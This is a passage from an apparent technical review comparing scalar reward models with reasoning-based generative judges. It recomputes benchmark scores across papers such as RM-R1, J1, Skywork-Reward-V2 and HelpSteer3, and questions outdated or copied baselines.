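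The two papers use the same model name, INF-ORM, with no version number, and both averages give the three difficulty levels equal weight. Chen, Li and colleagues say that they ran public baseline models themselves, and INF-ORM is public. Nearly all the disagreement is on the normal and hard comparisons. INF-ORM's easy scores almost match, at 91.8 in RM-R1 and 92.1 in Skywork. Its normal scores are 76.1 in RM-R1 (calculated from the average as 3 × 70.9 − 91.8 − 44.8) and 80.0 in Skywork, and its hard scores are 44.8 and 54.0. Differences in how the two teams formatted the conversations might explain the gap, but the cause is still unknown.

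Skywork's paper gives a third figure, 73.8, in a table about base models, which would make RM-R1's lead 1.7 points. This figure may be a copying error, since 73.8 is also INF-ORM's average over all seven benchmarks in the main results.

INF-ORM isn't the only baseline whose score differs between the two papers. Both report RM-Bench scores for eight scalar models. The Skywork paper's scores are higher for six of them and equal for two, and the average difference is 2.0 points. Each row below replaces one score in the judge's paper with the Skywork paper's figure and leaves the rest unchanged.

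| Scalar model and benchmark | Score in the judge's paper | Skywork's score | Judge | Original margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, RM-Bench | 70.9 | 75.4 | RM-R1 Distilled-32B | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, RM-Bench | 68.3 | 72.1 | RM-R1 Instruct-14B | +4.0 | +2.7 |
| Skywork 27B, RMB | 60.2 | 69.5 | RM-R1 Instruct-32B | +7.4 | +4.3 |
| Skywork 27B, PPE | 55.6 | 60.2 | J1-Llama-8B | +4.2 | −0.4 |

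The third row suggests that Skywork's 27B model is better than it looked in RM-R1's results. On RMB, Skywork's own scores put it level with the 8B model (69.5 and 69.2). A mix-up between the two released versions of the 27B model can't explain the gap between the papers, because the second version scores 69.4. A different way of scoring RMB also seems unlikely to explain it, because the papers agree on the 8B model to within 0.1 points. Something probably went wrong in one of the 27B runs.

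Skywork's figures also need checking. The second version of its 8B model scores 64.7 on RM-Bench, 7.1 points below the first. It scores 70.5 on the easy pairs, where style favours the right answer, and 74.2 on the normal pairs. But it scores only 49.3 when style favours the wrong answer, which suggests that style influences its scores, so it should do better on the easy pairs. I suspect an error in the table or the run.

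### A scalar model on J1's 70B base

NVIDIA's scalar models appeared in May 2025, the same month as RM-R1 and J1, so the first versions of those papers could hardly have included them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is also the base of J1-Llama-70B. They provide the 70B scalar baseline that J1 lacked, although they were trained on different preference pairs from J1.

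The HelpSteer3 data have four subsets: general, science and maths, code, and multilingual. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most closely. They trained scalar models on several combinations of the subsets, and on other datasets for comparison.

| Training data for the scalar model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual subset | 82.4 | 69.4 |
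| The three English subsets | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| All four subsets | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| INF-ORM's data | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Skywork's earlier data | 73.6 | 64.9 |

J1-Llama-70B scores 82.7 on RM-Bench, only 0.3 points above the multilingual model. It led INF-ORM on the same benchmark by 11.8 points, by RM-R1's measurement. The comparison with the multilingual model is slightly unfair to J1, because that model is the best of nine scalar models trained on different parts of HelpSteer3. J1 leads the model trained on all four subsets by 4.2 points. J1's JudgeBench score isn't comparable because J1 had to judge each pair correctly in both response orders.

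RM-R1's best judge leads the multilingual model by 1.5 points on RM-Bench (83.9 to 82.4), down from a 13.0-point lead over INF-ORM. It still leads in maths (91.8 to 82.4) and code (74.1 to 66.8), but by less than half as much as it led INF-ORM. In chat and safety it now trails by about five points on average.

On the hard comparisons, NVIDIA's multilingual scalar model scores 80.0 and RM-R1's best judge about 76.7 (44.8 + 31.9), even though these comparisons gave RM-R1 its largest lead over INF-ORM. That lead may therefore not be due to written reasoning. The choice of data can apparently teach a scalar model to ignore style. When both the right and wrong answers are short, NVIDIA's English and multilingual models choose correctly 84.6% and 84.7% of the time. When the wrong answer is long instead, the English model drops to 59.8%, but the multilingual one drops only to 78.3%.

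The model in the last row was trained on the dataset that supplied most of RM-R1's pairs. Training the same base model on the multilingual subset instead raises the RM-Bench score by 8.8 points. That gain is larger than the 8.5-point lead of RM-R1's best judge over INF-ORM as Skywork measured it (83.9 − 75.4).

### NVIDIA's judges, trained on the same pairs

Wang, Zeng and colleagues also trained judges by GRPO on HelpSteer3. The judge analyses the answers, then predicts a helpfulness score for each and how strongly people preferred one to the other on a six-point scale. Its reward is minus the sum of the errors in these three predictions. If people scored the answers 5 and 2 and chose point 1 on the scale, and the judge predicts 4, 2 and point 2, the reward is −(1 + 0 + 1) = −2. An output in the wrong format lowers the reward by another 100.

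The first attempt used the same Llama base as the scalar models and failed. The researchers then switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which NVIDIA made by shrinking that Llama model and training it to reason. These are the results with all four subsets:

| Base model | Kind of model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Scalar | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Judge | 72.5 | 53.4 |
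| Nemotron-Super-49B | Judge | 82.7 | 75.1 |
| Nemotron-Super-49B, 32 votes | Judge | 84.0 | 78.6 |

When both use the same base model, the scalar model beats the judge by 6.0 points on RM-Bench and 15.5 on JudgeBench. When the judge uses the reasoning base instead, it beats the scalar model by 4.2 and 6.2 points. Changing the base improved the judge by 10.2 and 21.7 points, far more than its lead over the scalar model. The comparison lacks a scalar model built on Nemotron, so we can't tell whether the second judge wins because it writes out its reasoning or because its network had learned more maths and logic.

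The judge's lead also depends on the data. With the English subsets, the judge leads by 2.9 points on RM-Bench (82.8 against 79.9) but trails by 0.3 on JudgeBench (73.4 against 73.7). With the multilingual subset, it leads by 1.8 points on RM-Bench and 2.9 on JudgeBench. Its lead in maths on RM-Bench is steadier, at between 8 and 11 points for all three choices of data.

J1 succeeded with Llama-3.3-70B as its base, so the failure of NVIDIA's first judge can't mean that judges need a base already trained to reason. J1's pairs mostly have a clearly wrong answer, while many of HelpSteer3's comparisons are matters of taste, and the two judges' rewards also differ. GRPO seems less dependable across datasets than the Bradley-Terry loss, as the failures of Feng and colleagues' judges also suggested.

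The scalar model took 30 machine-hours to train on the full HelpSteer3 data, using machines with eight H100 GPUs each. The Nemotron judge took 3,264, about 109 times as many. The researchers estimated that a single judgment takes more than 100 times as much compute as a scalar score, before any voting.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork released its second generation of scalar models in July 2025. The eight models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and are built on Qwen3 and Llama. They use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so they differ from other scalar models in their training data.

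Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. They began with a small set that people had checked. In each of eight rounds, they trained a reward model, tested it on the human-checked pairs, and looked for unlabelled pairs similar to those. They added eight new pairs for each one the model got wrong and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, for each one it got right, where p is the probability the model gave to the better answer. A correct prediction with p = 0.9 therefore added one pair, and one with p = 0.6 added four. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

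The first stage produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, which was automated, a pair was kept if its label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked data and also with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

The table below gives each model's average on the judges' own benchmarks, computed from Skywork's full results table. For example, Qwen3-8B's average on RM-R1's benchmarks is (93.7 + 82.6 + 81.2)/3 = 85.8. Each margin is the best judge's score minus the scalar model's.

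| Scalar model | RM-R1's three (best judge 81.5) | Margin | DeepSeek-GRM's four (best 72.8) | Margin | PPE (J1-Llama-70B 69.6) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 78.0 | +3.5 | 73.3 | −0.5 | 66.8 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.4 | −0.9 | 76.6 | −3.8 | 69.1 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8 | −4.3 | 80.2 | −7.4 | 72.9 | −3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 | −10.4 | 85.9 | −13.1 | 80.4 | −10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 94.4 | −12.9 | 88.5 | −15.7 | 83.5 | −13.9 |

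The last model is an experimental version that also learned from the discarded pairs, with their labels reversed. Both Llama-based 8B models score far above everything else. Their lead is odd because the 3B Llama model and the 4B Qwen model score almost the same on RM-Bench (81.1 and 81.6), but at 8B the Llama model leads by 10.2 points (92.8 against 82.6). Qwen3-8B is therefore the more cautious comparison, and it also beats the judges.

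J1 loses only on PPE. On RM-Bench, J1-Llama-70B and Qwen3-8B are level (82.7 and 82.6). The strongest later judge, J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask, comes closer to Qwen3-8B on PPE, scoring 71.8. It beats Qwen3-8B by 1.7 points on questions with checkable answers (76.8 to 75.1) but loses by 3.8 points on human preferences.

RM-R1's best judge still beats Qwen3-8B on RM-Bench, by 83.9 − 82.6 = 1.3 points. It trails by 2.8 points on RewardBench and by 81.2 − 69.8 = 11.4 points on RMB, and the RMB gap accounts for most of the reversal. The reported RM-Bench scores for INF-ORM differ by 4.5 points. If Skywork's way of running RM-Bench inflated every score by that much, Qwen3-8B's average would fall by 1.5 points to 84.3 and still be higher than the judge's, but the 1.7B model would no longer win.

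The large RMB gap calls for some caution. According to Liu, Zeng and colleagues, RMB's labels come from GPT-4's ratings, which people then checked. Skywork's annotators included GPT-4o, a related model. A scalar model that has learned GPT-4o's preferences could score higher on RMB without predicting human preferences any better. This can't fully explain the scalar model's lead, because Qwen3-8B also scores 70.6 on PPE Preference, where the labels come from people, and no judge from the four papers scores above 67.2 there.

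### What the reversals don't show

These scores don't show that a scalar model would beat a reasoning judge trained on the same data. The Skywork models were trained on 26 million pairs, compared with about 237,000 for DeepSeek-GRM, 72,000 for RM-R1 and 22,000 for J1. Nobody has trained a judge on the Skywork data. NVIDIA's judge took 1,632 machine-hours per pass through roughly 40,000 pairs. At that rate, one pass through the Skywork data would take about a million machine-hours, against about 20,000 for a scalar model of similar size. Being able to train on that much data is still an advantage of scalar models.

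Skywork's experiments largely rule out newer base models as another explanation, even though Qwen3 is more recent than the networks behind most of the judges. Skywork used the same data to train scalar models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base of RM-R1's Instruct-7B, and on two small models from Gemma-2, the family behind DeepSeek-GRM.

| Base model | Scalar model's average | Judge on the same base or family | Judge's margin |
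|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.2 | RM-R1 Instruct-7B, 73.9 | −9.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.3 | DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 72.8 | −3.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.5 | DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 72.8 | −11.7 |

The Llama-3.1-8B results best isolate the effect of data. J1's matched scalar control and Skywork's model both start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and use the same kind of loss, but the control scores 57.5 on PPE and Skywork's model scores 80.4. Better and more plentiful data therefore added about 23 points, ten times the 2.3 points that J1's reasoning and reinforcement learning added over the same control.

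Adding 12 million pairs without Skywork's checks barely changed the scores. With the checks, an early 8B model passed INF-ORM's average after training on about 290,000 pairs, not many more than DeepSeek-GRM used. That figure understates the work involved, because people, several language models and a series of reward models chose and labelled those pairs.

Reasoning models also helped label Skywork's pairs. The language models used included OpenAI's o4-mini and later Gemini 2.5 Pro and others with web search, and human annotators could consult models such as DeepSeek-R1. A scalar model trained on these labels learns from conclusions that other models reached by reasoning, so its success partly reflects the value of reasoning done before training rather than during judgment.

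Skywork's researchers took the language models that had annotated their training data and tested them as a single combined judge. It averaged 86.0 over seven benchmarks, about the same as the Llama-3.1-8B scalar model trained on that data. The experimental 40M version, the strongest scalar model, averaged 88.6 but trailed the combined judge on PPE Correctness (87.2 against 89.6) and JudgeBench (83.4 against 87.8). These two benchmarks have checkable answers, so working out the answer should help most there.

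After eight rounds, reward models with human guidance averaged up to 83.0, while those that relied only on language models and a reward model reached about 74.5.

A training set this large could easily include some test questions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. They then searched both prompts and answers for shorter matches, down to five, and used a large Qwen3 model to separate real overlaps from common phrases. They found no further contamination. These checks are more thorough than most, but they could miss a paraphrased question. The researchers also tracked their models' scores on these benchmarks throughout development, so some of their choices may favor these particular tests.

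### Results on newer benchmarks

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from Alibaba, avoids some of these problems by comparing both kinds of model on seven benchmarks, most of them chosen for being recent. It introduces RM-NLHF, a judge that earns extra reward if its critique makes the same main points as a human one. The paper adds this reward because judges often reach the right verdict with a bad argument. One of RM-R1's 7B judges did so in 44% of the cases it got right.

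The table leaves out general-purpose models. The averages are recomputed from the seven scores. RRM is the judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | SCAN-HPD | HREF | LitBench | WQ Arena | WPB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B (scalar) | 76.4 | 69.0 | 66.3 | 73.2 | 71.6 | 58.6 | 45.0 | 65.7 |
| URM-8B (scalar) | 80.1 | 80.0 | 70.1 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 58.1 | 48.8 | 67.7 |
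| Skywork-8B, second version (scalar) | 79.5 | 79.1 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 65.9 | 57.4 | 53.2 | 68.7 |
| INF-ORM-70B (scalar) | 80.8 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 71.8 |
| RM-R1-7B | 65.0 | 46.8 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 57.6 |
| RRM-7B | 67.9 | 50.8 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 58.9 |
| RM-NLHF-7B | 73.8 | 57.6 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 65.8 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 63.4 |
| RM-R1-32B | 78.2 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 71.0 | 69.3 | 59.9 | 63.7 | 70.4 |
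| RRM-32B | 79.4 | 73.4 | 76.0 | 72.7 | 67.5 | 58.8 | 62.8 | 70.1 |
| RM-NLHF-32B | 83.2 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 71.7 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 61.8 | 73.0 |

Nine of the ten averages match the printed ones, but the paper lists RM-NLHF-7B at 64.8 when the correct average is 63.4. The correction reduces the gain from rewarding good critiques at 7B from 3.2 points to 1.8 (63.4 − 61.6).

At 7B and 8B, every scalar model beats every judge. The best scalar average is 5.3 points above RM-NLHF-7B's and 11.1 above RM-R1-7B's. Larger judges mostly close the gap, but RM-R1-32B still trails INF-ORM by 1.4 points, although its own paper ranks it higher. Most of that deficit comes from RewardBench 2. Without it, INF-ORM leads by only 0.3 points (70.3 to 70.0). RM-NLHF-32B leads INF-ORM by 1.2 points, or by 0.9 without HelpSteer3, which was part of its training data.

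Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that judges improve more with size than scalar models do. RM-R1 gains 12.8 points from 7B to 32B, while INF-ORM, at 70B, scores only 3.1 points above the 8B Skywork model. But the judges in this comparison, like RM-NLHF, start from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. Before any judge training, the distilled 7B model averages 52.1 and the 32B model 66.7, a gain of 14.6 points. The trained judges gain less, so their improvement with size may simply come from the starting models.

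The scalar side of the comparison is weaker still, because the 8B models and INF-ORM came from different developers and used different data. Skywork's second-generation models vary in size but use the same data. On the seven benchmarks in Skywork's own results, the Qwen3 models average 70.9 at 0.6B, 75.2 at 1.7B, 77.8 at 4B and 79.3 at 8B. The Llama models average 72.3 at 1B, 77.1 at 3B and 85.8 at 8B. Scalar models trained on the same good data therefore improve with size up to 8B. We don't know whether they keep improving up to 32B or 70B, because Skywork stopped at 8B to limit costs. The RM-NLHF comparison includes none of these newer models.

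## Which scalar models later papers compared against

Most papers after RM-R1 compared their judges with scalar models released by the end of 2024, and two papers from November 2026 omitted the strongest of those models. Skywork's second-generation models have been available since July 2025, but only one of the six papers below includes them in its main results. In that paper, including them reduces the judge's lead over the best scalar model from 4.6 points to 1.1.

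The earliest of the six, *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), introduced NVIDIA's Branch-and-Rethink judge. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and the Fast-Slow Thinking RM of Wu and colleagues followed in early 2026. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the STEP-GRM judge, and *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the RightDiff judge. These last two papers share a first author.

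| Judge | Date | Base models | Scalar rivals in the main results | Source of the scalar scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-Rethink | Oct 2025 | Qwen3, 8B and 14B | RM-R1's nine, all from 2024 or earlier | Copied |
| CE-RM | Jan 2026 | Qwen3, 4B | None | – |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues' judges | Feb 2026 | Qwen3, 14B and 30B | Two Skywork models from 2024 | Copied |
| Fast-Slow Thinking RM | Mar 2026 | Qwen3, 4B and 8B | Ten, two of them from July 2025 | Probably copied, at least in part |
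| STEP-GRM | Nov 2026 | Qwen3, 4B and 8B | Six, all from 2024 or earlier | Almost certainly copied |
| RightDiff | Nov 2026 | Qwen3, 4B and 8B | Four, all from 2024 or earlier | Almost certainly copied |

### The list Branch-and-Rethink inherited

Branch-and-Rethink judges a pair of answers in two turns. In the first turn, it picks up to three criteria from a fixed list, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible faults in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those notes and picks the better one. It is trained with GRPO, which rewards both turns based on the final verdict. The training data are RM-R1's sources plus HelpSteer3.

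Jiao and colleagues describe their list of baselines as "largely inspired by" RM-R1's, and it has the same nine scalar models: SteerLM-RM-70B, Eurus-RM-7B, ArmoRM, Nemotron-4-340B, INF-ORM, two from InternLM2 and two from Skywork. The scores also match, including the two averages that RM-R1 got wrong. Their appendix adds several scalar models on single benchmarks, but none from Skywork's second generation.

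The next table compares both sizes of the judge with stronger scalar scores, using averages over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB.

| Scalar rival | Average | Margin of the 8B judge (82.6) | Margin of the 14B judge (84.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, as copied from RM-R1 | 78.8 | +3.8 | +5.4 |
| INF-ORM, as measured by Skywork | 80.3 | +2.3 | +3.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 82.4 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
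| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 85.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 |

The 14B judge still beats Skywork's newer 8B model on RM-Bench by 3.3 points (85.9 to 82.6). It trails by 1.6 on RewardBench and by 6.5 on RMB, where Skywork's training labels may give its models an advantage.

Jiao and colleagues knew of the newer models, because they name Skywork's paper as a source of published scores. They could also have used scalar models from their own company, NVIDIA. Three of the six researchers had worked on its HelpSteer3 paper, whose multilingual scalar model scores 82.4 on RM-Bench. The 14B judge beats that model by 3.5 points and INF-ORM by 15.0.

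The omission matters most for their general conclusion that scalar models "hit a distinct performance ceiling" at INF-ORM's 78.8, because a 1.7B scalar model had already passed that score three months earlier. They also use the ceiling to help justify the judge's longer running time. On their hardware, the 8B judge takes 9.5 seconds per comparison and INF-ORM takes 0.25, so the judge is 38 times slower than a scalar model almost nine times its size.

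Their ablations don't depend on the list. Merging the two turns into one lowers the average by 1.0 point at 8B (82.6 to 81.6) and 0.9 at 14B (84.2 to 83.3). The single-turn 8B version scores about the same as RM-R1's best 32B judge (81.5), most likely because of the newer base model and the added HelpSteer3 data.

### Shorter lists in November 2026

STEP-GRM writes criteria, decides which answer wins on each, then gives an overall verdict. During training, a separate frozen model judges the answers on each criterion separately, without seeing the overall verdict, and STEP-GRM earns extra reward for agreeing with that model. RightDiff starts by listing the differences between the two answers and marking which ones matter. It gets no reward for a wrong verdict, and its reward for a right one depends on how many of the differences in a reference list it found.

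STEP-GRM leaves out three of RM-R1's nine scalar models: Nemotron-4-340B, Skywork's 8B model and INF-ORM. Those three had the highest averages in RM-R1's main results. RightDiff also leaves out InternLM2-20B and Skywork's 27B model. Both papers average scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench, so readers can calculate the omitted models' averages from Jiao and colleagues' tables. INF-ORM's, for example, is (95.1 + 70.9)/2 = 83.0. The last row uses the scores in Wu and colleagues' main results.

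| Scalar model | Average | Listed by | STEP-GRM-8B's margin (81.5) | RightDiff-8B's margin (81.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | 79.1 | Both | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| Skywork 27B | 80.6 | STEP-GRM | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 80.8 | Neither | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Skywork 8B | 81.3 | Neither | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 83.0 | Neither | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | Neither | −6.7 | −7.1 |

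Chen, Huang and colleagues claim that RightDiff surpasses all open-source reward models. The INF-ORM result is enough to disprove this, and that model was almost two years old when they made the claim. The newer Skywork model in the last row has the same Qwen3-8B base as both judges. Even against the scalar models in the two papers' own tables, the judges' lead comes only from RM-Bench. On RewardBench, five of the six scalar models in STEP-GRM's table score higher than STEP-GRM-8B, and three of the four in RightDiff's table score higher than RightDiff-8B.

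The RightDiff paper does include a Skywork scalar model in another experiment. Chen, Huang and colleagues used several reward models to choose training pairs for a 7B chat model and then measured how often its answers won. The chat model's average win rate was 47.1% with either Skywork's scalar model or RightDiff-4B, and 48.7% with RightDiff-8B.

Both papers write "We evaluate" when describing their scalar baselines, but the scalar scores in STEP-GRM's table are very unlikely to be new measurements. All 60 of them (ten for each of six models) match the earlier tables to the decimal, whereas Skywork's RM-Bench scores for a similar list of models mostly differ from RM-R1's.

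### A rival trained on the same dataset

Wang, Liu and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained judges on HelpSteer3, where annotators had written down reasons for their preferences. They split those explanations into short separate points. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance, another language model matches them one-to-one with the human points, and a correct verdict earns

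$$R = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k)$$

where $|R_h|$ is the number of human points, $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason has a match and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. If people gave four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.42. A wrong verdict earns nothing.

Their best judge, with 30 billion parameters, averages 84.6 over RM-Bench and JudgeBench. That is 16.8 points above the better of their two scalar baselines, Skywork's first 27B model, which averages 67.8. They copied the scores for both scalar models and for NVIDIA's judge from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 paper. They didn't include the scalar models that NVIDIA had trained on HelpSteer3, although these are close to a matched-data control.

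| Scalar model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average | Judge's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, as listed | 70.5 | 65.0 | 67.8 | +16.8 |
| NVIDIA 70B, all of HelpSteer3 | 78.5 | 68.9 | 73.7 | +10.9 |
| NVIDIA 70B, English subsets | 79.9 | 73.7 | 76.8 | +7.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 73.4 | 78.0 | +6.6 |

The judge beats all four, so this result holds against stronger baselines than the paper used. The claim that the judge has the best RM-Bench score does not hold, because Skywork's Llama-based 8B model scores 92.8 and the judge scores 87.1.

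NVIDIA's scalar models are built on Llama-3.3-70B and the judge on Qwen3, and the judge was also trained on the human explanations. Without the explanations, the margin is much smaller. A 30B judge rewarded only for correct verdicts averages 80.3, and the 14B version averages 76.8, level with NVIDIA's English scalar model. With otherwise identical training, rewarding good reasons added 4.3 points at 30B and 6.1 at 14B.

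### Updated rivals and fresh measurements

Wu and colleagues kept several 2024 scalar models and added two of Skywork's newer ones, noting that these share the judge's Qwen3 base. Their 8B judge, which reasons only when its quick answer is uncertain, averages 84.3, compared with 79.7 for INF-ORM and 83.2 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Its 1.1-point lead over the Skywork model comes from RM-Bench (87.9 against 82.6), since it trails by 1.7 points on RewardBench and 0.4 on JudgeBench. Wu and colleagues did not include the stronger Llama-based 8B model from the same Skywork release in their main results.

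Papers that compare against newer models may still report the wrong scores for them. Wu and colleagues' main results list JudgeBench scores of 56.5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 69.0 for DeepSeek-GRM-27B. Jiao and colleagues' table gives the same numbers as the two models' RMB scores, so someone probably copied them into the wrong column.

Another generative judge, RRM-32B, has three different RM-Bench scores in these papers. Jiao and colleagues measured 84.0 and Hu and colleagues measured 82.8, while Wang, Liu and colleagues copied 73.1 from another paper.

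Hu and colleagues added the most new results. They ran ten released judges, all generative, to fill 28 missing entries in their main table. The closest model to a scalar one in that table is CLoud, the hybrid from the DeepSeek-GRM comparison.

The CE-RM paper doesn't report a comparison with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, a scalar model of the same size. The Skywork model scores 93.4 on RewardBench, 81.6 on RM-Bench and 69.3 on JudgeBench, an average of 81.4. With one evaluation per answer, CE-RM-4B scores 89.0, 79.8 and 73.7, an average of 80.8, which is 0.6 points lower. With four evaluations it averages 83.2, which is 1.8 points higher. CE-RM was trained on only about 5,700 pairs, compared with Skywork's 26 million, although a much larger model, Qwen3-Max, helped select those pairs and wrote examples for the judge to imitate. Nearly matching Skywork with so little data is more impressive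 than any of CE-RM's wins over other judges.

### Why pairwise judges have no standard RewardBench 2 score

RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, tests whether a model can pick the best of four answers to each question. A scalar model scores all four, and the answer with the highest score is its pick. A pairwise judge compares only two answers at a time, so researchers must decide how to combine its verdicts. Hu and colleagues call the benchmark incompatible with pairwise judges by design and leave the pairwise judges' cells blank.

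The rule for combining verdicts can change the score a lot, even when the judge's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a judge compares four answers in pairs and prefers the best one to any other 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the best answer has to beat each of the other three, the judge succeeds on 0.8³ ≈ 51% of questions. In a knockout, where the best answer needs only two wins, it succeeds on 0.8² = 64%.

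Some researchers convert pairwise verdicts into a score anyway. The RM-NLHF comparison lists RM-R1-32B at 72.6 and INF-ORM at 80.7, and part of that gap may come from the conversion. For the same reason, CE-RM's 74.6 can't safely be compared with INF-ORM's 80.7 unless both papers used the same protocol.

CE-RM avoids the problem because it is pointwise. It writes criteria after reading only the question, then uses them to score each answer from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. In training, it scores each answer several times, and the reward for each of the better answer's scores is the fraction of the worse answer's scores that it exceeds. For example, if the better answer gets 7 and 6 and the worse one gets 6.5 and 5, the reward is 1 for the 7 and 0.5 for the 6.

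Shared criteria seem to help more when there are more answers to compare. In a preliminary test by Hu and colleagues with Qwen3-Max, using shared criteria instead of separate ones for each answer raised scores by 0.3 points on RewardBench (two answers per question), 1.0 on RewardBench 2 (four) and 1.5 on RM-Bench (six).

The format also matters outside benchmarks. To rank eight answers during reinforcement learning, a pairwise judge that compares every pair must make 28 comparisons (8 × 7/2), whereas a pointwise judge or a scalar model only has to produce eight scores.

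### Supervised judges on the same base

The generative baselines in the November papers were more up to date. Both papers include an 8B judge from Foundational Automatic Evaluators (FARE), Salesforce's family of supervised generative judges. FARE-Qwen3-8B averages 78.0 over RewardBench and RM-Bench, 3.5 points below STEP-GRM-8B and 3.1 below RightDiff-8B.

In the same tables, a version of JudgeLRM built on Qwen3-8B averages 78.3. The supervised judge and this reinforcement-learned one share a base model, and their averages differ by 0.3 points. On RM-Bench, however, JudgeLRM leads by 14.8 points in maths (86.4 against 71.6) and trails by 7.8 in chat (54.2 against 62.0). The two judges' training data also differ, so this is only a rough comparison of the two methods.

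The closest supervised controls are the two November judges before reinforcement learning. Both had been trained to imitate evaluations written by a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. The averages below come from the papers' ablations.

| Judge | Supervised only | Then rewarded for verdicts only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP-GRM-4B | 77.6 | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| RightDiff-8B | 78.9 | 78.6 | 81.1 |

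Reinforcement learning on correct verdicts, the basic method behind RM-R1 and J1, raised the score by 0.7 points in one case and lowered it by 0.3 in the other. Most of the improvement came from also rewarding the reasoning. CE-RM gained more from reinforcement learning, scoring 81.1 on three benchmarks, up 4.6 points from 76.5 after its supervised stage. But that stage used only about 2,200 examples, compared with 20,000 for STEP-GRM and 50,000 for RightDiff. Reinforcement learning on verdicts may add less when a judge has already been trained to imitate many good evaluations.

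### Reasons to keep an old list

The only reason Jiao and colleagues give for their choice of benchmarks and baselines is that they follow RM-R1. Keeping the older baselines lets readers compare a new judge with earlier ones, but it doesn't explain leaving out a newer model, especially when Skywork had already published scores on all three benchmarks. The STEP-GRM and RightDiff papers describe their baselines without explaining why they chose them.

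A better argument for leaving out Skywork's model is that it was trained on much more data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues and Chen, Huang and colleagues each started from about 109,000 pairs, while Skywork used 26 million, roughly 240 times as many. Losing to such a model is therefore weak evidence about the judging method. But the old lists aren't matched on data either, because ArmoRM and InternLM2's scalar models also learned from far more pairs than these judges. Listing the number of training pairs beside each model, as Hu and colleagues do for their rivals, would show these differences without leaving out the strongest model.

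Suspected contamination could also justify caution, because nobody can fully check 26 million pairs for reworded test questions. But it is a weak reason to prefer the older Skywork models, because theirs is the training set with a documented overlap with RewardBench. Branch-and-Rethink, STEP-GRM and RightDiff all trained on a Skywork set of that name without specifying the corrected version.

A comparison with older scalar models supports claims only about those models. Branch-and-Rethink's 8B judge beats the best scalar models of 2024, whichever INF-ORM score one uses, but this doesn't show that it is the best open model or establish the limits of scalar models as a class.

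A paper can support claims about its judge's own training without comparing the judge to a scalar model. For example, Chen, Huang and colleagues measured how often their 8B judge reached the right verdict without finding the differences in the reference list. The rate was 11.5% after supervised training, 21.6% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict, and 5.1% with RightDiff's full reward.
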